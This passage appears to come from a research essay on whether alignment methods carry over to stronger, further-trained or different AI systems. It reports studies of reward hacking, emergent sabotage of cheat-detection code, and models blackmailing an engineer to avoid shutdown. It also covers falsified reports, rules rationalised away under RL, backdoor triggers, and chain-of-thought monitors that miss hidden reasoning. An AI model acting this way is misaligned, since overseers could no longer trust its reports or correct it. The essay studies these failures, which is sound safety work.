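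A long project also doesn't always need one agent that pursues the goal from start to finish. Gillen and Barnett use the history of integration to show how discoveries build on one another. Newton and Leibniz linked integration to differentiation in the 17th century, and Riemann defined it rigorously in the 19th. Mathematicians worked on the problems of their own day rather than pursuing that definition for two centuries, and their successors kept what was useful. A team of AIs could work the same way, though someone would still have to set small goals and judge the results.

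Another reason for doubt is that experts rely heavily on trained habit. In an established field they often see the right move at once, while novices try to reason it out and make mistakes. This is a weaker objection to Gillen and Barnett's claim, which is about unfamiliar obstacles, where habits are most likely to fail. They observed in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 pursued goals well on tasks like those in their training but often failed on unfamiliar ones.

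### Assisting research and doing it

Byrnes agrees that good alignment research takes strong consequentialist reasoning but thinks that assisting with that research does not. For example, Google Docs helps with his research without reasoning about anything. He would welcome tools that made researchers 20% more productive, but would not call them a plan for solving alignment.

The difference is partly one of degree. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as fast. A 20% speedup requires AI to take over only a sixth of the work. Gillen and Barnett's standard for useful alignment research by AI is a 30-fold speedup, which would require it to take over about 97%. An AI doing that much has to deal with nearly every kind of difficulty in the research. Gillen and Barnett expect the work to include unexplored mathematical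 theories, large experiments to test them, and engineering more complicated than today's largest models require.

If only a tenth of alignment research needed consequentialist reasoning, people could do that tenth themselves, leave the rest to AI, and still go up to ten times faster. Byrnes rejects plans that count on tenfold gains, so he presumably thinks the share is larger, though nobody has measured it.

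Byrnes also expects developers to have trouble noticing when an assistant starts to reason about consequences, because they would see it getting better at its job and be pleased. They could still judge its research, but its motives are harder to judge, and a model with bad motives may choose its output to mislead them.

A reader suggested a more modest plan to Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher. People would build tool-like assistants that are competent at philosophy, perhaps through learning from human text, and use them to work out how to align a consequentialist with long-range goals. The reader considered this risky but saw at least a 10% chance that the assistants would turn out competent by luck. Taylor expects AI tools to help much as enhancing human thought would. Because the tools learn from people, Taylor thinks they will be better at speeding up thinking and reducing random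 errors than at providing the benefits of a bigger brain. Taylor also points out that philosophers do many things for reasons other than solving problems, such as getting funding and pleasing powerful allies. A model trained on their writing could pick up those habits too.

### Two proofs from 2026

In the discussion where Byrnes distinguished assisting from doing, another participant asked whether an AI trained by RL to prove theorems would count as consequentialist. It would plan its way to a proof, but it wouldn't care what happened after it proved the current theorem. The question stopped being hypothetical in 2026, when AI systems proved theorems as hard as any on Gillen and Barnett's list.

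The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company ran groups of AI agents that could message each other within their group, read a stored copy of the internet and run code. It asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from other problems and gave them the solution. It also used its coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

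The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimated that the text the agents wrote across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

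Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. By Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had the idea of combining two methods from a much simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

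### Imitation, search and local goals

These results count against Byrnes's view of how far systems built on language models can go, at least in mathematics. He expected errors to pile up in any long project where models judged their own ideas. In the Navier–Stokes run, the Lean version came after the agents had their proof, so they seem to have judged many of their partial results by reading and calculation, and errors did not ruin the work. But the run differed greatly from Byrnes's thought experiment, in which models are sealed in a virtual world. The agents could look up existing mathematics, and the run lasted four days, which left little time for errors to accumulate.

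It is harder to tell whether the ability came from imitation or from RL. OpenAI disclosed that it had been training the model since August 28, but not how. Byrnes's two-sources argument implies that whatever the model did not learn by imitating people must have come from RL or planning, and he could say that the proofs show how much RL now contributes. Running the same agents on a model that had only been pretrained would help to settle this, but OpenAI did not report doing this.

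Search can also add a great deal of ability without changing a model's goals. Suppose a proof needs 100 intermediate results, and a model proves each of them correctly in one attempt out of 100. Its chance of proving them all in a single pass is 10⁻²⁰⁰. But if someone can check each result separately, the model needs only about 100 attempts at each, or 10,000 in total. The whole system then does something the model alone had practically no chance of doing, even though each attempt was aimed only at one intermediate result. Byrnes said that a decent model doing things its pretrained version had almost no chance of doing *might* count against him. He was right to be cautious, since such a feat needn't involve new goals.

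Choosing which intermediate results to aim for takes longer-range planning. People did some of this planning. Alpöge picked the general approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI decided which problem deserved more agents. Claude clearly did some too, since Alpöge describes dozens of moments when its suggestions left him in awe. Taylor distinguishes planning thoughts from planning actions in the world. A mathematician does both, considering which thoughts are likely to be fruitful and which actions would help, such as talking to a colleague. Taylor argues that on hard enough problems an AI will do better if it plans its thoughts, whether or not it also plans actions in the world. The Navier–Stokes agents did act on a small part of the world, by sending one another 2.7 million messages.

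By Gillen and Barnett's definition, then, these systems are approximately consequentialist about finding proofs. There is no sign in either result that they were also consequentialist about the rest of the world. In an old thought experiment, which LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. Claude had no opportunity to do anything like this, and it got its result without doing so.

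Snider (2026) argues in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that superhuman research has arrived before broad autonomy in the real world, and that this order is lucky because AI might automate alignment research before it is too dangerous to trust. Snider is also encouraged that Claude did not try to break into a university's computers to get someone else's solution, or talk Alpöge into an easier problem.

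Good conduct during a proof is weak evidence of good motives, though. A proof checker rejects false proofs, so an AI that is honest only when honesty serves its goals would behave like one that is always honest. Claude's persistence is slightly better evidence, because Snider doubts that Alpöge would have noticed if Claude had given up early. But an AI that cared only about finishing the proof would have persisted too.

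A commenter on Snider's essay thinks the good news depends on how hard alignment is. If it is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, AI may soon solve it. But the commenter suspects that lasting alignment is far harder, if it exists at all, in which case the same ability would speed up AI development long before it helped with safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams suggests instead that this ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so models might prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

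AI without long-range goals now looks more capable of doing the mathematical part of alignment research than it did in 2024. But proof checkers can't establish whether a mathematical theory describes a real AI well enough for people to trust it.

### Measuring coherence

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of consequentialism across many models by testing whether the models have consistent preferences about the world. They described many pairs of possible outcomes to each model, asked which outcome in each pair it preferred, and then looked for a set of numerical utilities that would account for the answers.

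A model's preferences are inconsistent if they form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random would produce cycles in about a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in under 1%. A single set of utilities also fitted the answers of more capable models better, and these models came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. In open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

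So greater ability does seem to bring one part of consequentialism, a stable ranking of outcomes. But the test doesn't show whether models act on that ranking. A model that imitated a thoughtful person with settled opinions would do well on it without ever planning to bring about the outcomes it said it preferred. The models compared also differ in ability, size and training all at once, so the comparison can't show which of these made the preferences more consistent.

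*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele, Gema and colleagues, looks at failures instead of preferences. An AI that steadily pursues a wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while a muddled one should go wrong in a different way each time. The researchers ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the error into bias, which is the same from run to run, and variance, which is not:

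incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average. It has no bias and a variance of 16, so its incoherence is 1. Both models have an average squared error of 16.

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were often more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but less coherent in several settings. The researchers conclude that failures of future AI on hard tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

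This is evidence against the idea that greater ability automatically brings single-minded behaviour, but incoherence is measured as a share of the error, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 16 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50% even though both kinds of error have shrunk. High bias also doesn't always come from pursuing a goal, since a model may simply make the same arithmetic mistake every time. And most of the tasks had known right answers, so a model with a hidden goal would have had little to gain by failing on purpose.

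The two studies can both be right. A model may give consistent answers about which outcomes are better and still lose track of what it is doing during a long task, as people often do. This combination is a problem for reusing alignment research, because a successor that got better at long tasks could start to act effectively on preferences that its predecessors had held with little effect.

Everitt and colleagues' goal-directedness score comes closest to separating effort from ability, since it compares what a model achieves with what its own skills would allow. They found that a model's score was fairly similar across tasks and that prompts urging it to try harder changed the score only moderately. This suggests that the score reflects a lasting feature of the model, not just the wording of a request. But a high score shows that a model uses its full ability on an assigned goal, which is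 what users want. A model could score 1 on every task without having any preferences that last beyond the task.

### What RL on verifiable tasks adds

Training that rewards success might make models consequentialist, even if size and ability do little by themselves. Reward hacking is the most visible sign of this, because a model that cheats to pass a test is putting the reward ahead of the task its developers intended.

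METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a second set of mostly software tasks. The models could see the scoring code in the first set, which probably explains much of the difference. The same model can therefore look much more honest on some tasks than on others, depending on whether it can see a way to cheat. OpenAI had trained o3 heavily with RL, but o3 was also more capable than earlier models, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the cheating was due to RL.

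MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, came closer to isolating the effect of RL by following one model through training. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with RL on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

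Another result from the same experiments suggests that the model was learning what sort of character it was, based on whether its actions counted as wrong, rather than becoming a consequentialist. We would expect this from a system that still relies heavily on imitation. When the training prompts described cheating as acceptable, the model kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. If rewards had simply taught the model to care more about success, this change to the prompts should have made little difference. The experiment also began with documents about cheating and used tasks with known flaws, so it doesn't show how much cheating RL would produce on well-designed tasks. The MONA experiments isolated the effect of later rewards better, though even there a model could have learned the multi-step hacks as habits.

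Developers can penalise the cheating they find, but Gillen and Barnett explain how this could work for the wrong reason. Suppose developers use RL to train an AI to solve puzzles, and punish it whenever it hacks the program that checks its solutions. They hope to teach it that hacking is wrong, but they might instead teach it a false belief, such as that hacking never succeeds. The AI would then behave well until it discovered that the belief was false.

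In the project example, an AI that cares only about approval and fears discovery values a falsified report at 0.9 − 2*p*, where *p* is the chance of discovery, and an honest one at 0.6. If training has convinced the AI that *p* is 50%, falsifying is worth −0.1 and it reports honestly. Its reports don't let its developers distinguish it from the AI that subtracts a penalty of 0.5 for falsifying. Later, while doing research, it learns that *p* is really 5%. Falsifying is now worth 0.8, and the AI starts to cheat without further training or any change in what it wants. Gillen and Barnett argue that an AI doing novel science has to discover new facts and learn new skills for itself, so the more useful it is as a researcher, the more chances it has to correct a belief like this.

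## Do alignment methods keep working on stronger, further-trained and different systems?

An alignment method that works on today's model can fail later because the next model is more capable, further training undoes the method's effects, or the next system learns in a different way. Most experiments test methods on more capable models, but prolonged RL that rewards results could also change how a model makes decisions.

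### Predicting a stronger model's failures

If alignment carries over from weaker to stronger models in a regular way, results from weaker models should help predict how a stronger one will behave. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested this for fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. Examples with one narrow fault can make a model misbehave in many other ways, and developers usually find out only by testing the model afterwards.

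The study covers 17 language models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, flattery and resistance to oversight. Some datasets teach a particular fault, like giving deliberately poor help with code. Others contain ordinary questions and answers, or real conversations with some faulty ones mixed in. For each kind of failure, Chen and colleagues gave the models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. They recorded a failure if a model chose the misaligned answers significantly more often after fine-tuning, and the increase was larger than the usual drift in its scores after harmless fine-tuning.

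Forecasters had to estimate the chance of this in advance. The main test had 426 cases, each combining a model, a dataset and a kind of failure. The models were the five most capable in the study, and the datasets had been set aside for the test. The failure appeared in 95 of the cases. The researchers scored forecasters by AUROC, which is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

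Three leading language models scored between 0.57 and 0.64 when they were given 100 of the training examples and some facts about the target model. When they were also given the results of training weaker models on the same data, they scored between 0.72 and 0.76. Most of the gain came from the result of a single weaker model, and results beyond about seven models added no further gain.

So weaker models' results are informative, but perhaps less than these scores suggest. A forecaster that used only how often each kind of failure had occurred in other training runs, and no information about the new dataset, would score 0.713, even though it would do no better than chance at ranking datasets by their risk of causing, for example, flattery. Part of the gain from seeing weaker models' results may come from learning which failures are common.

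The best forecaster scored 0.801 without any results from the dataset in question. An AI auditor read the data and rated how strongly it pushed a model towards misbehaviour. A simple formula then combined this rating with how common the failure was and how the target model behaved before training. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, this forecaster was still wrong 30% of the time.

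Some of what remains unpredicted may come from how particular models react to particular datasets. Among the weaker models, the kind of failure accounted for 8% of the variation in outcomes, the dataset for 33% and the model for 19%. The remaining 40% includes measurement noise as well as any effects specific to a pairing of model and dataset. A developer could know that a dataset is usually harmless and that a model is usually robust, and still wrongly predict how that model will react to that dataset.

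Testing on weaker models can also lead researchers to choose the wrong forecasting formula for stronger ones. On weaker models and new datasets, flexible formulas scored up to 0.95 and the simple one scored 0.92. On the stronger models, the flexible formulas fell to between 0.74 and 0.77, while the simple one scored 0.79. The datasets differed too, so the models' greater ability may not explain the whole drop.

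These results all concern ability, as every model learned by imitating about 1,000 examples and none went through RL as part of the study. Even the strongest models, such as GPT-4.1, are far behind those of late 2026. Multiple-choice answers may also be poor predictors of how a model behaves. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove risky examples from a real dataset, models trained on the rest usually gave better answers to the multiple-choice questions, but an audit of GPT-4.1 in open conversation found no clear benefit.

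### Small versions of frontier models

Outside researchers usually can't train or inspect the strongest models. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi et al., 2025) proposes that governments require any company that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters (weights), a similar design and the same training data and objectives. Later in training, it would learn to reproduce the large model's answers (distillation). Researchers anywhere could develop safety methods on the analog, and the company could apply them to the original. The paper estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, roughly 0.1% of what it costs to train a frontier model.

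Upadhyay and colleagues' best evidence comes from steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to encourage or suppress a behaviour. In one study they cite, researchers planted a hidden trigger that made models misbehave. They found a vector that disabled the trigger in a model with half a billion parameters, then translated it for models with up to 3 billion. In those larger models, the trigger had worked almost every time, but with the translated vector it worked less than 5% of the time. In another study, vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters worked on a model with 8 billion about as well as vectors made for that model. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels.

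The steering experiments transferred vectors to models at most eight times larger than the source models. An analog at the 5% limit would be 20 times smaller than its original, and one at 0.5% would be 200 times smaller. Translating a vector also requires access to both models' internals, so outside researchers would depend on the company for this last step.

Distillation creates a further problem for work on consequentialist AI, because the analog would learn by imitation what the original may have learned by RL. Suppose a large model falsifies project reports because doing so wins approval, while its analog falsifies them because it has learned to imitate the large model's reports. A steering vector that suppresses made-up figures might completely stop the analog from falsifying reports, but the original might then use a reviewer's login to get approval. An analog trained with its own RL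 would be a better test if it were capable enough to find such alternatives.

Some methods get weaker as models improve. Researchers often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), an account of work at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A small analog might have to write down steps that its original can do without writing them down, so a monitor could catch misbehaviour in the analog but miss the same misbehaviour in the original.

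### Teaching a model why

A method can also fail when a model meets a new kind of situation. Anthropic's alignment training for Claude models had used mostly examples of ordinary chat, which was enough while people mainly used the models for chat. But when researchers tested the Claude 4 models as agents with tools in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

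Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. The models misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The researchers then compared ways to fix the problem in Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often the model misbehaved in three dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training data amounts below are in tokens, the fragments of text that models read.

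| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% or less |

Examples of the right behaviour did little by themselves, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that also explained the reasons for it worked much better. In the advice data, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the AI only discusses what to do. These conversations looked much less like the test, but they worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that resembled it. Their quality mattered a great deal. In the last step of producing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's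 statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

The model trained on the advice also did best on an automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on invented dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. So training on a test can make the test useless for predicting how a model will behave elsewhere.

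Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. In one comparison, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments, Anthropic found that training a model on documents about its principles and then fine-tuning it reduced misbehaviour more than fine-tuning alone, with either 1,250 or 80,000 fine-tuning examples. The benefit persisted with more fine-tuning, at least when the fine-tuning also taught good behaviour.

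Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements each time. This is some evidence that the methods transfer between generations, but other parts of the training changed too. The researchers also say they have no systematic evidence of how well the methods work as models grow.

Lindsey was less encouraging in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which came from the best of many datasets that the team tried. Several of the others generalised badly. By December, Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the good scores on fictional dilemmas did not mean the problem was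 solved.

The dilemmas are relevant to consequentialism because each gives a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. But the goal comes from a few lines in the prompt. A model that can drop such a goal might be much less able to drop one that months of RL had rewarded.

### When later training rewards the opposite

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the improvements would last through RL. They prepared several versions of a small Claude model, some trained on the constitution and some not, and ran RL on tasks meant to make the models less harmful. The versions that started out better stayed better, and RL improved them further. But the reward favoured the same behaviour as the earlier training, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

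Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tried the harder case in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, to follow a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The original model did not particularly favour those cheeses or American companies, so the last two rules made it easy to check whether the training had worked. Afterwards, the models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company.

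The researchers then used RL to reward the models for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model's share of seriously harmful answers to new requests of this kind had risen from 8% to 82%. The share was 60% for the models trained on the constitution, but they had caught up after 120 steps. When the RL also rewarded them for following the constitution on some of the other requests, they still reached 65%. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm learned about as slowly, so that rule wasn't responsible for the delay.

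Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models argued in their written reasoning that their rules did not apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers. The models had not simply forgotten their rules, and reminding them of the constitution did not bring their refusals back.

In the project example, a penalty of 0.5 keeps the AI from falsifying a report. RL that rewards approval could reduce this penalty. It could also leave the penalty unchanged but teach the AI to think of a changed figure as a correction, which is how the model in the clinical trial test logged its invented values. The penalty would then never apply, and the falsified report would be worth 0.9, against 0.6 for an honest one. If its developers asked, the AI would still say that it objects to falsifying, and this would be true in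 the sense that it still had the penalty.

An AI that cared only about results would not need these excuses, except to mislead anyone reading its reasoning. The models behaved more like people who find reasons why a rule doesn't apply to them. So RL can override an action-based preference without first turning a model into a pure consequentialist.

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues used RL to train the models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, then gave them problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. On one set of these problems, the original model cheated 3% of the time before this training and 38% after. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, and devoting about a quarter of the training to questions about the constitution did not reduce the cheating. On another set of problems, AI monitors caught fewer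 cheats by the constitution-trained models than by the original model, apparently because the constitution-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot.

The effects of the earlier training lasted better on behavior that the RL didn't reward. On short writing tasks, the models trained on the constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model. After the RL on harmful requests, they lied barely more than before on a separate honesty test, while the original lied more. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived both kinds of RL, but the preference for America often faded, even when the RL didn't train against it.

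Giving reasons for the constitution's rules made little difference. This seems to contradict the Claude results, but the reasons were quite different from those in Claude's training. One version of the constitution told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. The advice data for Claude showed how to weigh the ethical considerations in case after case, so training on it is more like learning to make a judgement than learning a justification.

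These experiments address the question of reuse more directly than comparisons between weak and strong models, because they keep the model the same and change what it is rewarded for. They are deliberately extreme. In the first experiment, half the requests used the format in which harmful answers were rewarded, and in the second, every coding task allowed cheating. The model was small, and Khursheed and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights.

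Byrnes's account of selection suggests that conditional niceness might spread much more slowly if most of the faulty tasks, where cheating helps, were fixed. In the earlier example, cheating helped on every task, and conditional niceness passed 50% after six rounds. If cheating helped on only one task in ten, the ratio of conditional to lasting niceness would grow by a factor of 1.05 each round instead of 1.5, and conditional niceness would take 46 rounds to pass 50%. The remaining faulty tasks would still increase conditional niceness, though, unless other training counteracted them.

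How well good behaviour resists that pressure may depend on how developers taught it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used RL on realistic scenarios to strengthen a model's beneficial traits. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful examples and compared it with a version without the RL. Their tests included compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

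| Test | Fall in score without the RL | Fall in score with the RL |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with the Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The model with the RL was much harder to corrupt, but the comparison doesn't show that the beneficial scenarios were the reason. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that any large amount of RL might make a model's existing behaviour harder to change. That would help developers who taught good behaviour early, but if they had first rewarded a model for cheating, the cheating would be harder to undo.

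Other results are mixed. Khursheed and colleagues cite one study in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later RL to improve capabilities, and another in which a small share of conflicting fine-tuning data erased the effects of training on aligned documents. For many promising methods, nobody has checked whether the effects survive further training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents have found ways to reduce alignment failures that also work on models up to 4.7 times larger. But according to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the team did not test whether the improvements last through extensive RL on other tasks.

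### AI that is not a language model

Byrnes expects that the most dangerous AI won't be a language model. It might, for example, learn to act through RL before it knows much about the world, or gain most of its abilities after release by adding to a memory. Today's results might not hold for such a system, but developers could repeat many of the experiments on it.

Behavioural tests are the easiest to reuse because they don't depend on how a system works inside. Developers could run the blackmail dilemma on any agent that can read messages and use tools. They could also reuse automated audits like Anthropic's.

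Experiments that deliberately create flawed systems should carry over too. Researchers could train a new kind of system on the coding tasks where MacDiarmid and colleagues' model learned to cheat, and see whether its misbehaviour spread similarly. They could also have one team plant a hidden goal in the new system and see which methods help another team find it. The results might differ from those for language models, but researchers would already know which questions to ask and how to set up the tests.

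Methods for studying a model's inner workings may transfer in part. Many of these methods break the model's activity into a large number of components, only a few of which are active at once. A different system with broad knowledge would probably also need only a little of that knowledge for any one task, so the approach should still make sense. If systems that learn about the same world come to represent it in similar ways, researchers might be able to translate a new system's internal activity into a language model's, and from there into English. Transferring steering vectors between models offers modest support for this, but so far researchers have done it only between language models.

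Other methods depend on something the new system may not have. Researchers can't read a chain of thought if the system doesn't reason in words. Training on documents about a constitution, or on stories of admirable AIs, works by changing what a model has learned from text about how AIs behave. It wouldn't work on a system like MuZero, which learned by playing games against itself rather than from text.

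Pretraining may also give language models a stability that systems without it would lack. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) cites evidence that language models resist further training and tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Developers can use this by putting better examples into the pretraining data. A system that learned everything from rewards would, if it reverted at all, revert to whatever had earned rewards before.

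Even a test that developers can run unchanged may stop measuring what it used to. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattering language models might predict nothing about a system that generalises differently. For example, a planner trained to get projects approved might use a language model to talk to people. If someone asked whether it would falsify a report, the language model would answer as a decent person would, while a separate part of the system chose the plan. A sufficiently capable system of any kind might also behave well in training just so that its developers don't change it.

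In a reply to Byrnes, Greenblatt predicts that RL from human feedback will carry over to such systems. The prediction is about whether developers could apply the method, and they probably could, because people can rate the actions of any system they can observe. The method might not give the same result, though, because a system that had not picked up human habits by imitation would have to learn good conduct from the ratings alone.

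Alignment research on language models could still be useful even if none of its methods worked on the new system. Language models will probably help build that system, and trustworthy ones could monitor it, design tests for it and protect the computers it runs on. As with bootstrapping, they would have to try hard at this work, not merely avoid sabotage. The benefit would also depend on how much of their effort went into safety rather than into building the new system sooner.

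### Memory and learning after release

A model without lasting memory begins every task as the same system its developers tested. If it learns during a task that a certain kind of cheating goes unnoticed, it loses that knowledge when the task ends. Gillen and Barnett give the example of an AI that behaves well because it overestimates its chance of being caught. This example is more worrying if the AI can remember, because it needs to learn the true chance only once. If it makes a note of this, it will falsify every later report. Copies that share a memory would all start to cheat at about the same time.

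Developers could inspect notes written in plain language and delete the dangerous ones. They would have a harder time with continual learning, in which a system keeps adjusting its own weights as it works. Byrnes expects AI that goes far beyond human knowledge to need this ability. The system in use would then gradually become different from the one that passed the tests.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes an experiment with very small networks that shows how quickly further training could undo good conduct. The networks first learned this conduct from humans, then trained in a sandbox that rewarded only finishing the task. In one group, the probability of breaking the rules rose from below 0.7% before the sandbox to 99.9% after 500 rounds in it. At every learning speed tested, this group passed 99% within five encounters with each situation.

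Replay, which means continuing to train a network on its old experience along with the new, prevented this in some networks. Networks of another type that replayed all their experience broke the rules at most 0.01% of the time, both before and after the sandbox.

But replay preserves bad lessons as well as good ones. Some networks spent 2,000 rounds in the sandbox and then 20,000 learning from humans. They still broke the rules about 10% of the time, close to the sandbox's 9% share of their total experience. If a larger system learned this way, adding good examples after it had learned to cheat would reduce the cheating but not eliminate it.

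These networks are far simpler than a language model and had no pretraining, so language models may not change at the same speed. Choosing what to replay will probably still be difficult. The small networks replayed experience from the situations in which they later had to act. Khursheed and colleagues instead mixed questions about the constitution into RL on coding tasks. Some of the questions were about not gaming a metric, but the models cheated on code as much as before. Developers who want replay to keep an AI honest may therefore need examples from the kinds of work where it might cheat, and they won't have examples from the new kinds of work that an AI keeps taking on as it learns on the job.

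## Can a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one?

When an AI takes on a new kind of work, its developers may have no examples of honest work to train it on. They could instead train it using an older, weaker AI's judgments of its attempts. Some of those judgments will be wrong, so the plan depends on what a strong model learns from a supervisor that makes mistakes.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

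Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise an AI far more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. The team worked at OpenAI and included Leike and Sutskever. Weak-to-strong training, as they set it up, has three steps:

1. Train a small model on questions with correct answers, then use it to label new questions. Some of its labels will be wrong.
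2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, the best the student could be expected to do.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the supervisor's score and the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 74% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 14 ÷ 20, or 0.7. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, would also score 60%, and its PGR would be 0.

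Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and tried three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense | Above 0.2 even across very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 across some small gaps | Adding models of intermediate size |
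| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the conversations without their ratings: a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 |

The confidence method adds a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's own answer, even when the label contradicts it. If a report is labelled "falsified" but the student is fairly sure the report is honest, the added term pushes the student towards "honest" while the ordinary term pushes it towards "falsified".

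Reward modelling, the step in RL from human feedback that predicts people's ratings, is the task closest to alignment work and had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that RL from human feedback will probably work poorly on superhuman models unless someone improves it.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

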